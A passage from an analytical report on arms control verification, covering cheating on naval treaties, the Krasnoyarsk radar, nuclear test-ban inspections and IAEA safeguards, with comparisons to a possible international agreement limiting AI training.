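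The Office of the US Trade Representative went further the same month, announcing that China "has not fundamentally altered" the practices it had criticized (USTR 2018). IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* reported the office's charge that state-backed attacks on American companies were growing more intense and more sophisticated. According to The Standard's *US accuses China of unfair trade*, the office relied on private security firms for its finding that Chinese hacking had continued unabated, in fields from artificial intelligence to farm machinery. This is hard to reconcile with the dramatic drop Joyce described. His account is more credible, because he was conceding a point that weakened his own accusation, while the trade office was building the case for tariffs on China and had reason to describe the theft as continuous. China's foreign ministry responded by pointing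 to a white paper on how firmly the country protected intellectual property.

American prosecutors also charged Chinese hackers with stealing from several companies, including Trimble, which makes satellite positioning equipment, and in October 2018 they charged Chinese intelligence officers with overseeing thefts from aerospace firms. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, suggests that Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial spying and "just intended to stop getting caught". If so, part of the fall that FireEye measured came from fewer intrusions being detected. Alternatively, the promise may have lost its value to China, because by mid-2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods anyway.

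### Why one pledge lasted longer

A government that secretly kept its nuclear artillery shells would have gained little. It would have had to guard and maintain them, and it could have used them only in a war in which it had plenty of other nuclear weapons. Stolen trade secrets are useful in peacetime. A single design can save a company years of research, and the same hackers can go on to steal from a hundred other firms. Almost any chance of getting caught was therefore enough to meet the compliance condition in 1991, while the hacking pledge needed a good chance of detection or a severe penalty. It is also much easier to resume hacking than to rebuild 2,000 warheads.

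Yet outsiders could detect breaches of the hacking pledge much more easily. The theft takes place on the victim's computers, so American companies and the investigators they hire can find traces of it without access to China. They cannot easily prove who ordered the theft or what the stolen files were for. If Russia kept its nuclear mines, by contrast, the evidence would be inside a guarded Russian depot, and fourteen years after Gorbachev's promise the State Department could only complain that Moscow had not reported on them. The nuclear promise lasted and the hacking pledge did not, even though the nuclear promise was harder to check, which suggests that the temptation to cheat mattered more than the chance of detection. An agreement to limit AI training would combine a large reward for cheating with evidence kept inside the cheater's own buildings.

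The trusting side risked little in either case. Bush destroyed weapons his army no longer had much use for, and he kept the bombs in Europe, the option of putting nuclear weapons back on ships, and thousands of long-range warheads. If Moscow had cheated on everything, the United States would have faced a larger Soviet stock of short-range weapons, as it had for decades, and could still have deterred their use.

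In 2015 the United States gave up only a practice that it denied having. The main drawback was that it postponed sanctions while waiting to see what China would do. American companies could also have relaxed their security too soon, though FireEye blamed its disappointing sales on the change in the attacks rather than on careless customers. Bloomberg reported that Washington was considering sanctions again by November 2018, a little over three years after Obama had held them back.

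## Whether agreements create false security: naval limits and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The lulling effect occurs when an agreement leads a party to relax its defences or vigilance more than the facts justify. A company that relaxed its security because China had promised to stop hacking would be an example. Richard Perle, a Defense Department official under President Reagan, argued in a 1983 *Newsweek* article that democracies will not make sacrifices for security unless they feel in danger, and that any appearance of cooperation with Moscow would "diminish the sense of apprehension" (quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*).

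### What would count as lulling

To show that an agreement lulled a country into false security, a critic would need to find that the country relaxed, that it did so because of the agreement, and that the remaining threat did not justify it. Lower defence spending after signing is not enough. A government that buys fewer anti-tank missiles because a treaty has eliminated half its rival's tanks is benefiting from the treaty.

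The cause is the hardest of these to establish, because governments also disarm when they run short of money or when voters are tired of war. If the agreement was responsible, the relaxation should begin after it and go further in the areas it covers than elsewhere. Cuts that started earlier or hit the whole military at once point to budgets or public mood. The best evidence would be documents in which officials cite the agreement as their reason for cancelling a weapon or dismissing a warning.

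An agreement can also harm an honest party that has no false sense of security. If a navy keeps to a limit while its rival exceeds it, the navy is weaker even if its admirals suspect the cheating all along.

If a treaty would lull a government into carelessness, the government needs more confidence in its rival before it signs. In the earlier example, an honest party that gained 20 from mutual compliance and lost 30 when cheated had to be 60 percent confident that its rival would comply. If the treaty made it careless and so doubled its loss to 60, it would need to be 75 percent confident, because 60/(20 + 60) is 0.75.

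### Warships heavier than declared

Dodge (2026) traces the problem to the years between the world wars in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute sceptical of arms control. She writes that Japan and Germany built significantly more tonnage than the Washington naval agreements permitted and faced very few consequences.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five powers. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no cruiser 10,000. Germany was not a party. The Treaty of Versailles restricted its navy much more severely until 1935, when Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, and 45 percent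 in submarines.

Neither the 1922 Washington treaty nor the 1935 agreement provided for inspection. Under the Washington treaty, governments told one another the weight and main dimensions of each new battleship. A foreign naval attaché might estimate a ship's length and width from the shore, but the limits applied to its weight, which also depends on how deep it sits in the water.

Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they weighed more than 11,000 after its shipyards strengthened the hulls. Germany declared the battleship *Scharnhorst* at 26,000 tons and the *Bismarck* at 35,000, but built them at about 32,000 and 41,700. The German surface fleet was still below the 35 percent ratio when war began in 1939, so Germany cheated on the size of individual ships but not of its fleet. Japan's largest battleship, the *Yamato*, at about 64,000 tons, broke no limit, because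 Japan had announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaties and began building the ship after they expired.

The United States built less than the treaties allowed. In 1934, twelve years after the Washington treaty, Congress had to authorise the ships needed to bring the navy up to its limits. But trust in Japan explains little of this. Congress was short of money during the Depression, and many voters wanted no part in another war. American naval officers went on planning for a war with Japan throughout.

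Britain had also relaxed before it signed any of the naval treaties. In 1919 its cabinet told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. Ministers dropped that rule in 1932, three years before the agreement with Germany. The treaties did stop Britain from starting any new battleship between 1923 and 1936. The battleships it began in 1937 had 14-inch guns, the limit in a later treaty, while the *Bismarck* had 15-inch guns. These disadvantages came from keeping to the treaties, and Britain would have faced them even if it had known the *Bismarck*'s true weight.

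British naval planners came closest to being lulled. They accepted Germany's declared figures for the *Bismarck*, which were false and could not be checked, and some took the shallow draught those figures implied as a sign that Germany was building for the Baltic and not for the Atlantic. Still, this did not keep Britain from rearming. Japan's open refusal in early 1938 to say whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons prompted a faster response than Germany's false figures had, and Britain, the United States and France raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

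### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Large radars take years to build, so a country preparing a nationwide missile defence would probably start with them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 therefore allowed new missile-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could track incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them.

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected such a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, close to important Soviet missile bases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the radar was ten storeys tall and had been under construction for several years. American analysts expected it to begin operating in 1987. Detection was therefore slow, but unlike the discovery of Biopreparat, it came about four years before the violation would have been useful.

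Soviet officials said the station was for tracking objects in space, but they didn't believe it themselves. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Soviet official who worked on arms control, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials also accused the United States of a breach, arguing in *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* that it had put a large new radar into service at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory.

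Soviet officials then tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. In July 1988 they offered to dismantle it if the United States observed the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. They halted construction that October and suggested turning the station into a space research centre. Mikhail Gorbachev did not promise to remove it without conditions until September 1989. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he also called it a strategic blunder that had made Washington wary of further agreements. Workers had begun taking it down by May 1990.

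The United States does not seem to have trusted the treaty in these years. President Reagan announced research into a new missile defence in March 1983, four months before the satellite detected the radar. After the discovery, American suspicion spread well beyond Krasnoyarsk. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press article, quotes a 1985 government report that considered several Soviet activities together and warned that Moscow might be preparing to defend its whole territory.

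The Reagan administration published lists of alleged Soviet treaty violations, with seven in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. A 1988 study directed by Gloria Duffy judged all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant, according to American Foreign Relations. If that study was right, the government was too suspicious rather than falsely secure. Roberts, who has written on treaty enforcement, thinks Soviet cheating also made specialists less ready to believe that states keep their promises.

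American missile defence is a better candidate for lulling. The ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, let each side keep one defended site. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow, but Congress voted in 1975 to close the American site in North Dakota just as it was becoming operational. The treaty probably made that vote easier, since it ruled out expanding the site into a national defence. But the site was expensive and a large Soviet attack would have overwhelmed it, so closing it was not obviously careless.

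### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned about a different failure before any of these nuclear treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) summarises his reasoning in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

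A democracy that discovers a breach may do nothing effective. Iklé expected condemnation from world opinion to fade quickly, "because memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions might work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, but would be hard to sustain because they could endanger the injured government's other policies. The cheater could also plan how to discourage or absorb the reaction as carefully as it had planned to avoid detection.

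Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures only bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement. He summed up the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A cheater that is caught loses only its gain, so in the compliance condition c is zero, g/(g + c) is 1, and only certain detection would deter it. Punitive measures add new military spending that could leave the cheater worse off than before. But they require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must pay for the weapons and risk a more intense arms race.

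The American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar supports some of this pessimism. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States had called the radar a violation at once. Yet on 5 August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that the administration had been "strangely silent" and that Congress was ignoring the evidence. A Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished in the autumn of 1988.

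But Moscow wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Washington refused to conclude one until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The United States gave up little by refusing, since it was already suspicious of Soviet promises, and the refusal was easier to sustain for years than sanctions. The Soviet government paid to build and then demolish a station that it never put into service. Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race also helped a great deal, and a Soviet leader who cared less about a new treaty could have finished the radar.

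Dodge thinks that democracies usually respond weakly to violations because elected leaders become invested in the agreements they inherit or sign. No government wants to tell voters that they are less safe, so officials play down violations, and people who object get a reputation as alarmists. This would create false security among the public even if the intelligence services were fully alert. The Reagan administration's annual lists of Soviet violations are a counterexample, although that administration had inherited the ABM Treaty and had less reason to protect it. Dodge suggests giving agreements less fanfare and having Congress require each administration to set out likely violations, and the consequences for them, in advance. She admits that such a document could not bind later governments.

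### Whether spending fell

If Perle was right, American military effort should have declined after agreements. Sean Lynn-Jones studied the question in a chapter on the lulling and stimulating effects of arms control in *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a volume commissioned by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The contributors used detailed histories of past agreements to test common claims about arms control. A reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* reported that, on the book's evidence, agreements did not lull the United States into spending less on defence, "quite the contrary".

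One reason may be that presidents have to win over sceptics to get a treaty approved. Scoville (1977), a former American arms control official, wrote that President John F. Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to get wide support for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested at a higher rate than before the agreement, even if the treaty made Americans feel safer.

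Rising budgets do not rule out a lulling effect, because spending might have risen even more without a treaty. Cold War evidence also may not apply to periods when the public saw no great enemy. Dodge points out that after the Cold War the United States delayed or cancelled the modernisation of its nuclear weapons while China built up its own forces. But she says the West made its reductions because it expected trade to turn China and Russia into liberal countries, so on her account arms control contributed little to the false security.

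Supporters of agreements add that intelligence budgets often rise after a treaty because someone has to monitor compliance. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to test for the Cold War, when the United States kept its total intelligence budget secret. The public record does show that suspicion rose under the ABM Treaty and that a satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar while the treaty was in force.

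### The argument about AI and China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants international controls on AI because it "intends to cheat". They expect American law to make companies in the United States more or less obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They also think China is behind in building advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up".

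Dodge and Hochberg believe that checks on compliance could not prevent this. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a fraudulent email campaign at noon, and inspectors would find no change in what a country possesses. (According to a note in the paper, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the part containing this argument, and the two authors edited it.) They also take up Iklé's theme, though they do not cite him, noting that Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles were known at the time but the other countries lacked the political will to enforce it.

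Most of this is an argument about unequal compliance, in which the United States slows down because it obeys the law. That could happen even if every American official distrusted China. Dodge and Hochberg come closer to describing false security when they write that treaties limited what Americans learned about the regulated weapons, while an unscrupulous rival went on learning. Similarly, American AI researchers who kept to a training limit might know less about what stronger models can do, and might fail to recognise signs of such a model in China.

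A full lulling argument would also have to claim that an agreement would lead Washington to watch Chinese data centres less closely, loosen export controls or neglect the security of its own laboratories. So far American officials have done none of these things. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. This is weak evidence against lulling, since the promises at Shenzhen were vague and required little of either side. A detailed treaty that a president had celebrated might have a stronger effect on officials who wanted to protect it.

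The comparison also needs a realistic account of the alternative. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and other inputs, and to develop AI as fast as possible, but they describe the current controls as poorly enforced. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to such chips through cloud services. Officials who assumed that export controls were holding China back could be falsely reassured even without a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in these inputs would halve in five to ten years, and expect it to fade sooner without better enforcement.

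The Krasnoyarsk case suggests that under an AI agreement, the United States would need its own way to detect violations and something to withhold in response. American officials kept monitoring Soviet territory with satellites that did not depend on Soviet cooperation, and when they found a breach, they had another treaty to withhold. An AI agreement that reduced American intelligence on China, or left Washington with nothing more to offer or refuse, would deserve much of the criticism that agreements create false security.

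## Nuclear test bans: how much inspection states will accept

American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar without Soviet help, but they could not observe a nuclear explosion at the bottom of a shaft. Seismographs could record the tremor, but in the early 1960s analysts often could not distinguish it from a small earthquake. Confirming a test required an on-site inspection, and governments that wanted to ban nuclear tests argued for almost forty years about how often foreign inspectors could visit.

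### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped nuclear testing, without a treaty, while they negotiated a ban. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, recounts that this pause lasted nearly three years, although doubts about verification troubled the talks, and that it ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

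According to a Hoover Institution history, Soviet and Western scientists endorsed a system for monitoring tests in 1958, and the talks came close to an agreement in 1960. But in 1959 other scientists had described a way to cheat, known as decoupling, in which a bomb is exploded in a large underground cavity to make its seismic signal much weaker. The physicist Pierce Corden writes that in 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and on inspections of suspicious tremors. An American participant recalled, in an interview published in 2016 by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, that the United States "would not buy any plan without on-site inspection".

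The two governments then haggled over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, against an American request for 20, and withdrew even those in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, again offered two or three. He seems to have expected this to settle the matter, because he believed an American negotiator had mentioned a figure between two and four. President Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten, already a reduction from twelve to twenty. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven. In April, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from the time, the Americans and British were believed to have offered 30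 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

The difference between three and seven visits can matter, though it looks too small to wreck a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs record 50 unexplained tremors in a year and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors visited three tremors at random, they would have about a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one test. With seven visits, the chance would be about 55 percent. (Real inspectors would do better, because they would pick the most suspicious tremors.) In the earlier examples, a 25 percent chance of detection deterred a government with little to gain from cheating, while one that saw a decisive prize needed 75 percent. Three visits would have been enough to deter the first government, and even seven would not have deterred the second. The choice between three and seven therefore mattered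 only if Soviet leaders were somewhere in between, and seismologists could not tell Kennedy whether they were. His own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's published record of American diplomacy.

Khrushchev ended the bargaining over inspections on 15 July 1963 by refusing to permit any. The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* reproduces the telegram in which the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported the refusal. Harriman and his British colleague said they would prefer a complete ban but would accept one covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where tests could be detected from outside the country. The three governments signed the resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it entered into force in October.

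The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world. It did not slow the arms race much. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years. Some of those tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which the treaty forbade. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, show that the two superpowers treated such leaks as technical violations and avoided criticizing each other in public.

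Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that China would stand alone in refusing. A treaty without inspectors suited that purpose, because countries without nuclear weapons gave up almost nothing by joining. By 2013, 108 countries had signed, according to Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years*, including six of the nine with nuclear weapons. France, China and North Korea had not, and France and China had gone on testing in the atmosphere for years. The three can't have stayed out for fear of inspectors, because the treaty provided for none.

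### Why access frightens governments

Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he was "not sure" he fully understood why inspections gave the Soviet Union such difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation that applies well beyond nuclear tests. Access that lets a rival confirm compliance may also show that rival where to aim its missiles, or how weak the inspected country is.

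They set this out in a model with one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. A state that succeeds lets its rival know, since it wants the bargaining power, so the deal ends then too. Leaving aside a discount for later payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

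(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the total value that the deal saves for the two sides. The watcher could offer all of it as a reward and withdraw it on discovering a breach. G is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught, and k is the cost of trying to arm.

Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2. The right side is then 18 and the left side is 8 + 32τ, so the watcher must notice at least 31 percent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 200, the minimum rises to 94 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspections.

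If monitoring from outside cannot catch enough cheating, the state has to admit inspectors. Their access must not reveal so much that the other side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. In the example, suppose that any access good enough to catch more than half of all attempts to cheat would also expose the state's missile sites. A deal is then possible when the weapon is worth 100, because inspectors need to catch only 31 percent of attempts, but not when it is worth 200, because they would need to catch more than half. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon, because the watched state would lose nothing by accepting near-perfect monitoring.

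Their evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how few weapons the country had, which one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both his bodyguard and the concealment of his weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams.

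In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) missiles, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see secret American technology. The two sides instead agreed that each would inspect one of the other's production sites, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

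The test-ban record fits the argument well. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, concluded that the main Soviet worry about inspections was military, because "territorial access might yield additional target information" for an American strike. In 1959 Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had nothing to protect. American sincerity is also open to question, since Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse.

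The weak point is that it is hard to tell a severe risk from a mild one before seeing whether the governments agreed. Soviet leaders accepted the INF inspections after deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country, although the missile plants had not changed. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty, which may have made the risk look smaller to him. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that the uncertainty caused by changes such as a new leadership can make arms control possible.

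The naval case is also less clear-cut than Coe and Vaynman suggest. British officials expected to detect any large excess in tonnage without inspectors, yet they accepted Germany's false figure for the *Bismarck*.

### Technologies that inspectors cannot separate

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this tradeoff worst. They examine distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, or how widely armies and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian versions look alike, an observer needs closer inspections, and if the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose many other things.

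Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. They classified some in more than one period, which gives 29 cases. In five cases, military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

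Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft as technology advanced. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from possible weapons, and in 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The two superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the inspections that might help could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

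Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is isolated from other military technology. A reactor that makes electricity can also make bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Test bans caused more trouble because inspectors had to go wherever the ground had shaken, and Kennedy conceded that a suspicious tremor might coincide with a sensitive Soviet defence site. Inspections risked exposing secrets about the location more than the technology. Data centres may combine both difficulties, since the same chips can serve companies, spies and armies. However, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them between missile silos and biotechnology because they are large and use a lot of power.

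The two researchers made the classification themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. Several of those would have been hard to reach agreement on for other reasons. Armies find drones and cyber weapons useful, for example, and see little reason to give them up.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs on the other side of the world could easily detect a blast that size. But checking compliance also required estimating how large the blast was, and seismographs were less reliable for that.

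Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion from the magnitude of its seismic waves, and the conversion depends on the rock. The hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If a tenfold increase in power adds 0.75 to the magnitude and the Kazakh rock adds 0.3, an analyst who used the Nevada conversion for a Soviet test would overestimate its power by a factor of about 2.5. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 375.

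The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Seismologists including Lynn Sykes disputed this, arguing that the government's method made Soviet tests look larger than they were. Once the treaty was ratified, each side was to give the other geological data on its test sites and the measured power of calibration explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that the Reagan administration rejected the treaty because of concerns about verification. As a result, the United States did not receive data that would have reduced those concerns.

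Both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway. In 1987 they began negotiating new checks, and the next year they tried them out in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed let them estimate the bomb's power without relying on distant seismographs. The Soviet test also gave seismologists an explosion of known size in Kazakh rock to compare with earlier signals.

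The experiment showed that foreign crews could work beside a live nuclear device without the host calling off the visit to protect its secrets. Under a new protocol, signed in June 1990, each side could take measurements at the other's test site when a planned explosion exceeded 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty, which entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The last Soviet test had taken place seven weeks earlier, on 24 October, so the American right to measure Soviet explosions under the treaty took effect only after Soviet testing had ended.

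The inspections were useful even though the limit seems to have held without them, as SALT II did for several years. The dispute had damaged relations for most of the 1980s and given opponents an argument against every further test ban. The experiment restored confidence in the measurements more than it changed Soviet behaviour.

### The comprehensive ban of 1996

Scientists had been preparing to monitor a complete ban long before governments were ready to sign one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from East and West. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, in which countries sent recordings from their own stations to shared data centres. Daley credits its two decades of work with concepts used in the treaty's verification system, though he thinks there is less time for AI. The group's success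 also depended on timing, since scientists had agreed on a monitoring system in 1958 too, but governments did not adopt it then.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Baker describes a network of about 300 stations that monitor for tests by measuring tremors, sound waves and airborne particles. The stations already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection, and inspectors could search no more than 1,000 square kilometres. These verification rules are much stricter than those of the 1963 treaty, but they fall far short of "anytime, anywhere" inspections.

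By 2025, 187 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 178 had ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. In 2023 Baker counted eight that had not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification that November.

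More countries joined the 1996 treaty than the 1963 one, which had no inspections, so stricter checks did not put off most of the world. The pattern is reversed among the nine countries with nuclear weapons. Six of them signed the 1963 treaty, but only Britain and France have ratified the 1996 one and stayed in. The difference probably has more to do with what the treaty bans than with inspections. India objected that the treaty let the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals without a timetable for disarming. Israel is a better example of the tradeoff between inspections and participation, as it has cited possible abuse of on-site inspections among its reasons for not yet ratifying. When the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, opponents argued that the checks were too weak and doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Stronger inspections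 might have won over some senators but made Israel less likely to ratify.

Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, Daley argues that scientists can measure the limits of their instruments, but how much of the remaining doubt to accept is a political choice. In the argument over decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater would find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion perfectly. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to a government that was caught. Both sides based their arguments on real physics. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, think domestic critics have power only because inspections are dangerous, since otherwise governments could grant whatever access the most suspicious critic demanded.

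The National Academy of Sciences sided with supporters of the 1996 treaty. According to the National Security Archive, the Academy judged that secret tests would bring minor benefits and a substantial risk of detection. Critics were already accusing Russia and China of testing secretly, and supporters called the evidence flimsy.

The accusation has since become official. In November 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were testing underground without admitting it. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state who had presented the germ-weapons proposal in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide others. China denied this. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the sensor network, said the network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear explosion.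 But he has said it reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and DiNanno said China had prepared for tests in the hundreds of tons.

A test that small has at most about 3 percent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Even with identical data, a government applying the "adequate" standard of the 1970s could reasonably ignore it, while one applying the Reagan administration's "effective" standard could not. An inspection might have narrowed the disagreement by looking for a cavity or traces of radioactive gas, though some of the evidence would have disappeared after six years. The treaty's inspectors cannot visit the site, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

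## Nuclear safeguards: weak checks that were strengthened after Iraq

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while the Soviet Union was still refusing to admit American inspectors. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required most other countries to admit international inspectors. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to make nuclear weapons, and were allowed civilian nuclear technology.

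The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. These checks, called safeguards, were limited for two decades. Governments strengthened them after the agency missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

### Checking what governments declared

A member tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors visit those places, measure the material and compare their results with the operator's records. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved it between visits. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect in time if a country diverts a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb. The focus on material makes sense because, as Baker notes, obtaining it is the hardest step in making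 a nuclear weapon.

The IAEA was formally allowed to examine all the nuclear material in a country, declared or not, but in practice it checked declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. It could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but had never done so to look for a secret plant. It later acknowledged that its system had only a limited ability to judge whether a country's declaration was complete.

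Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of attempts to divert declared material but only 5 percent of secret plants. A government that wanted a bomb would build a secret plant, so only the 5 percent would matter for deterrence. By the earlier compliance condition, checks that weak deter a government only if it would lose at least 19 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. The checks on declared sites were still useful because they forced a cheater to make its own bomb material, which is slow and expensive.

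### Behind the earth banks at Tuwaitha

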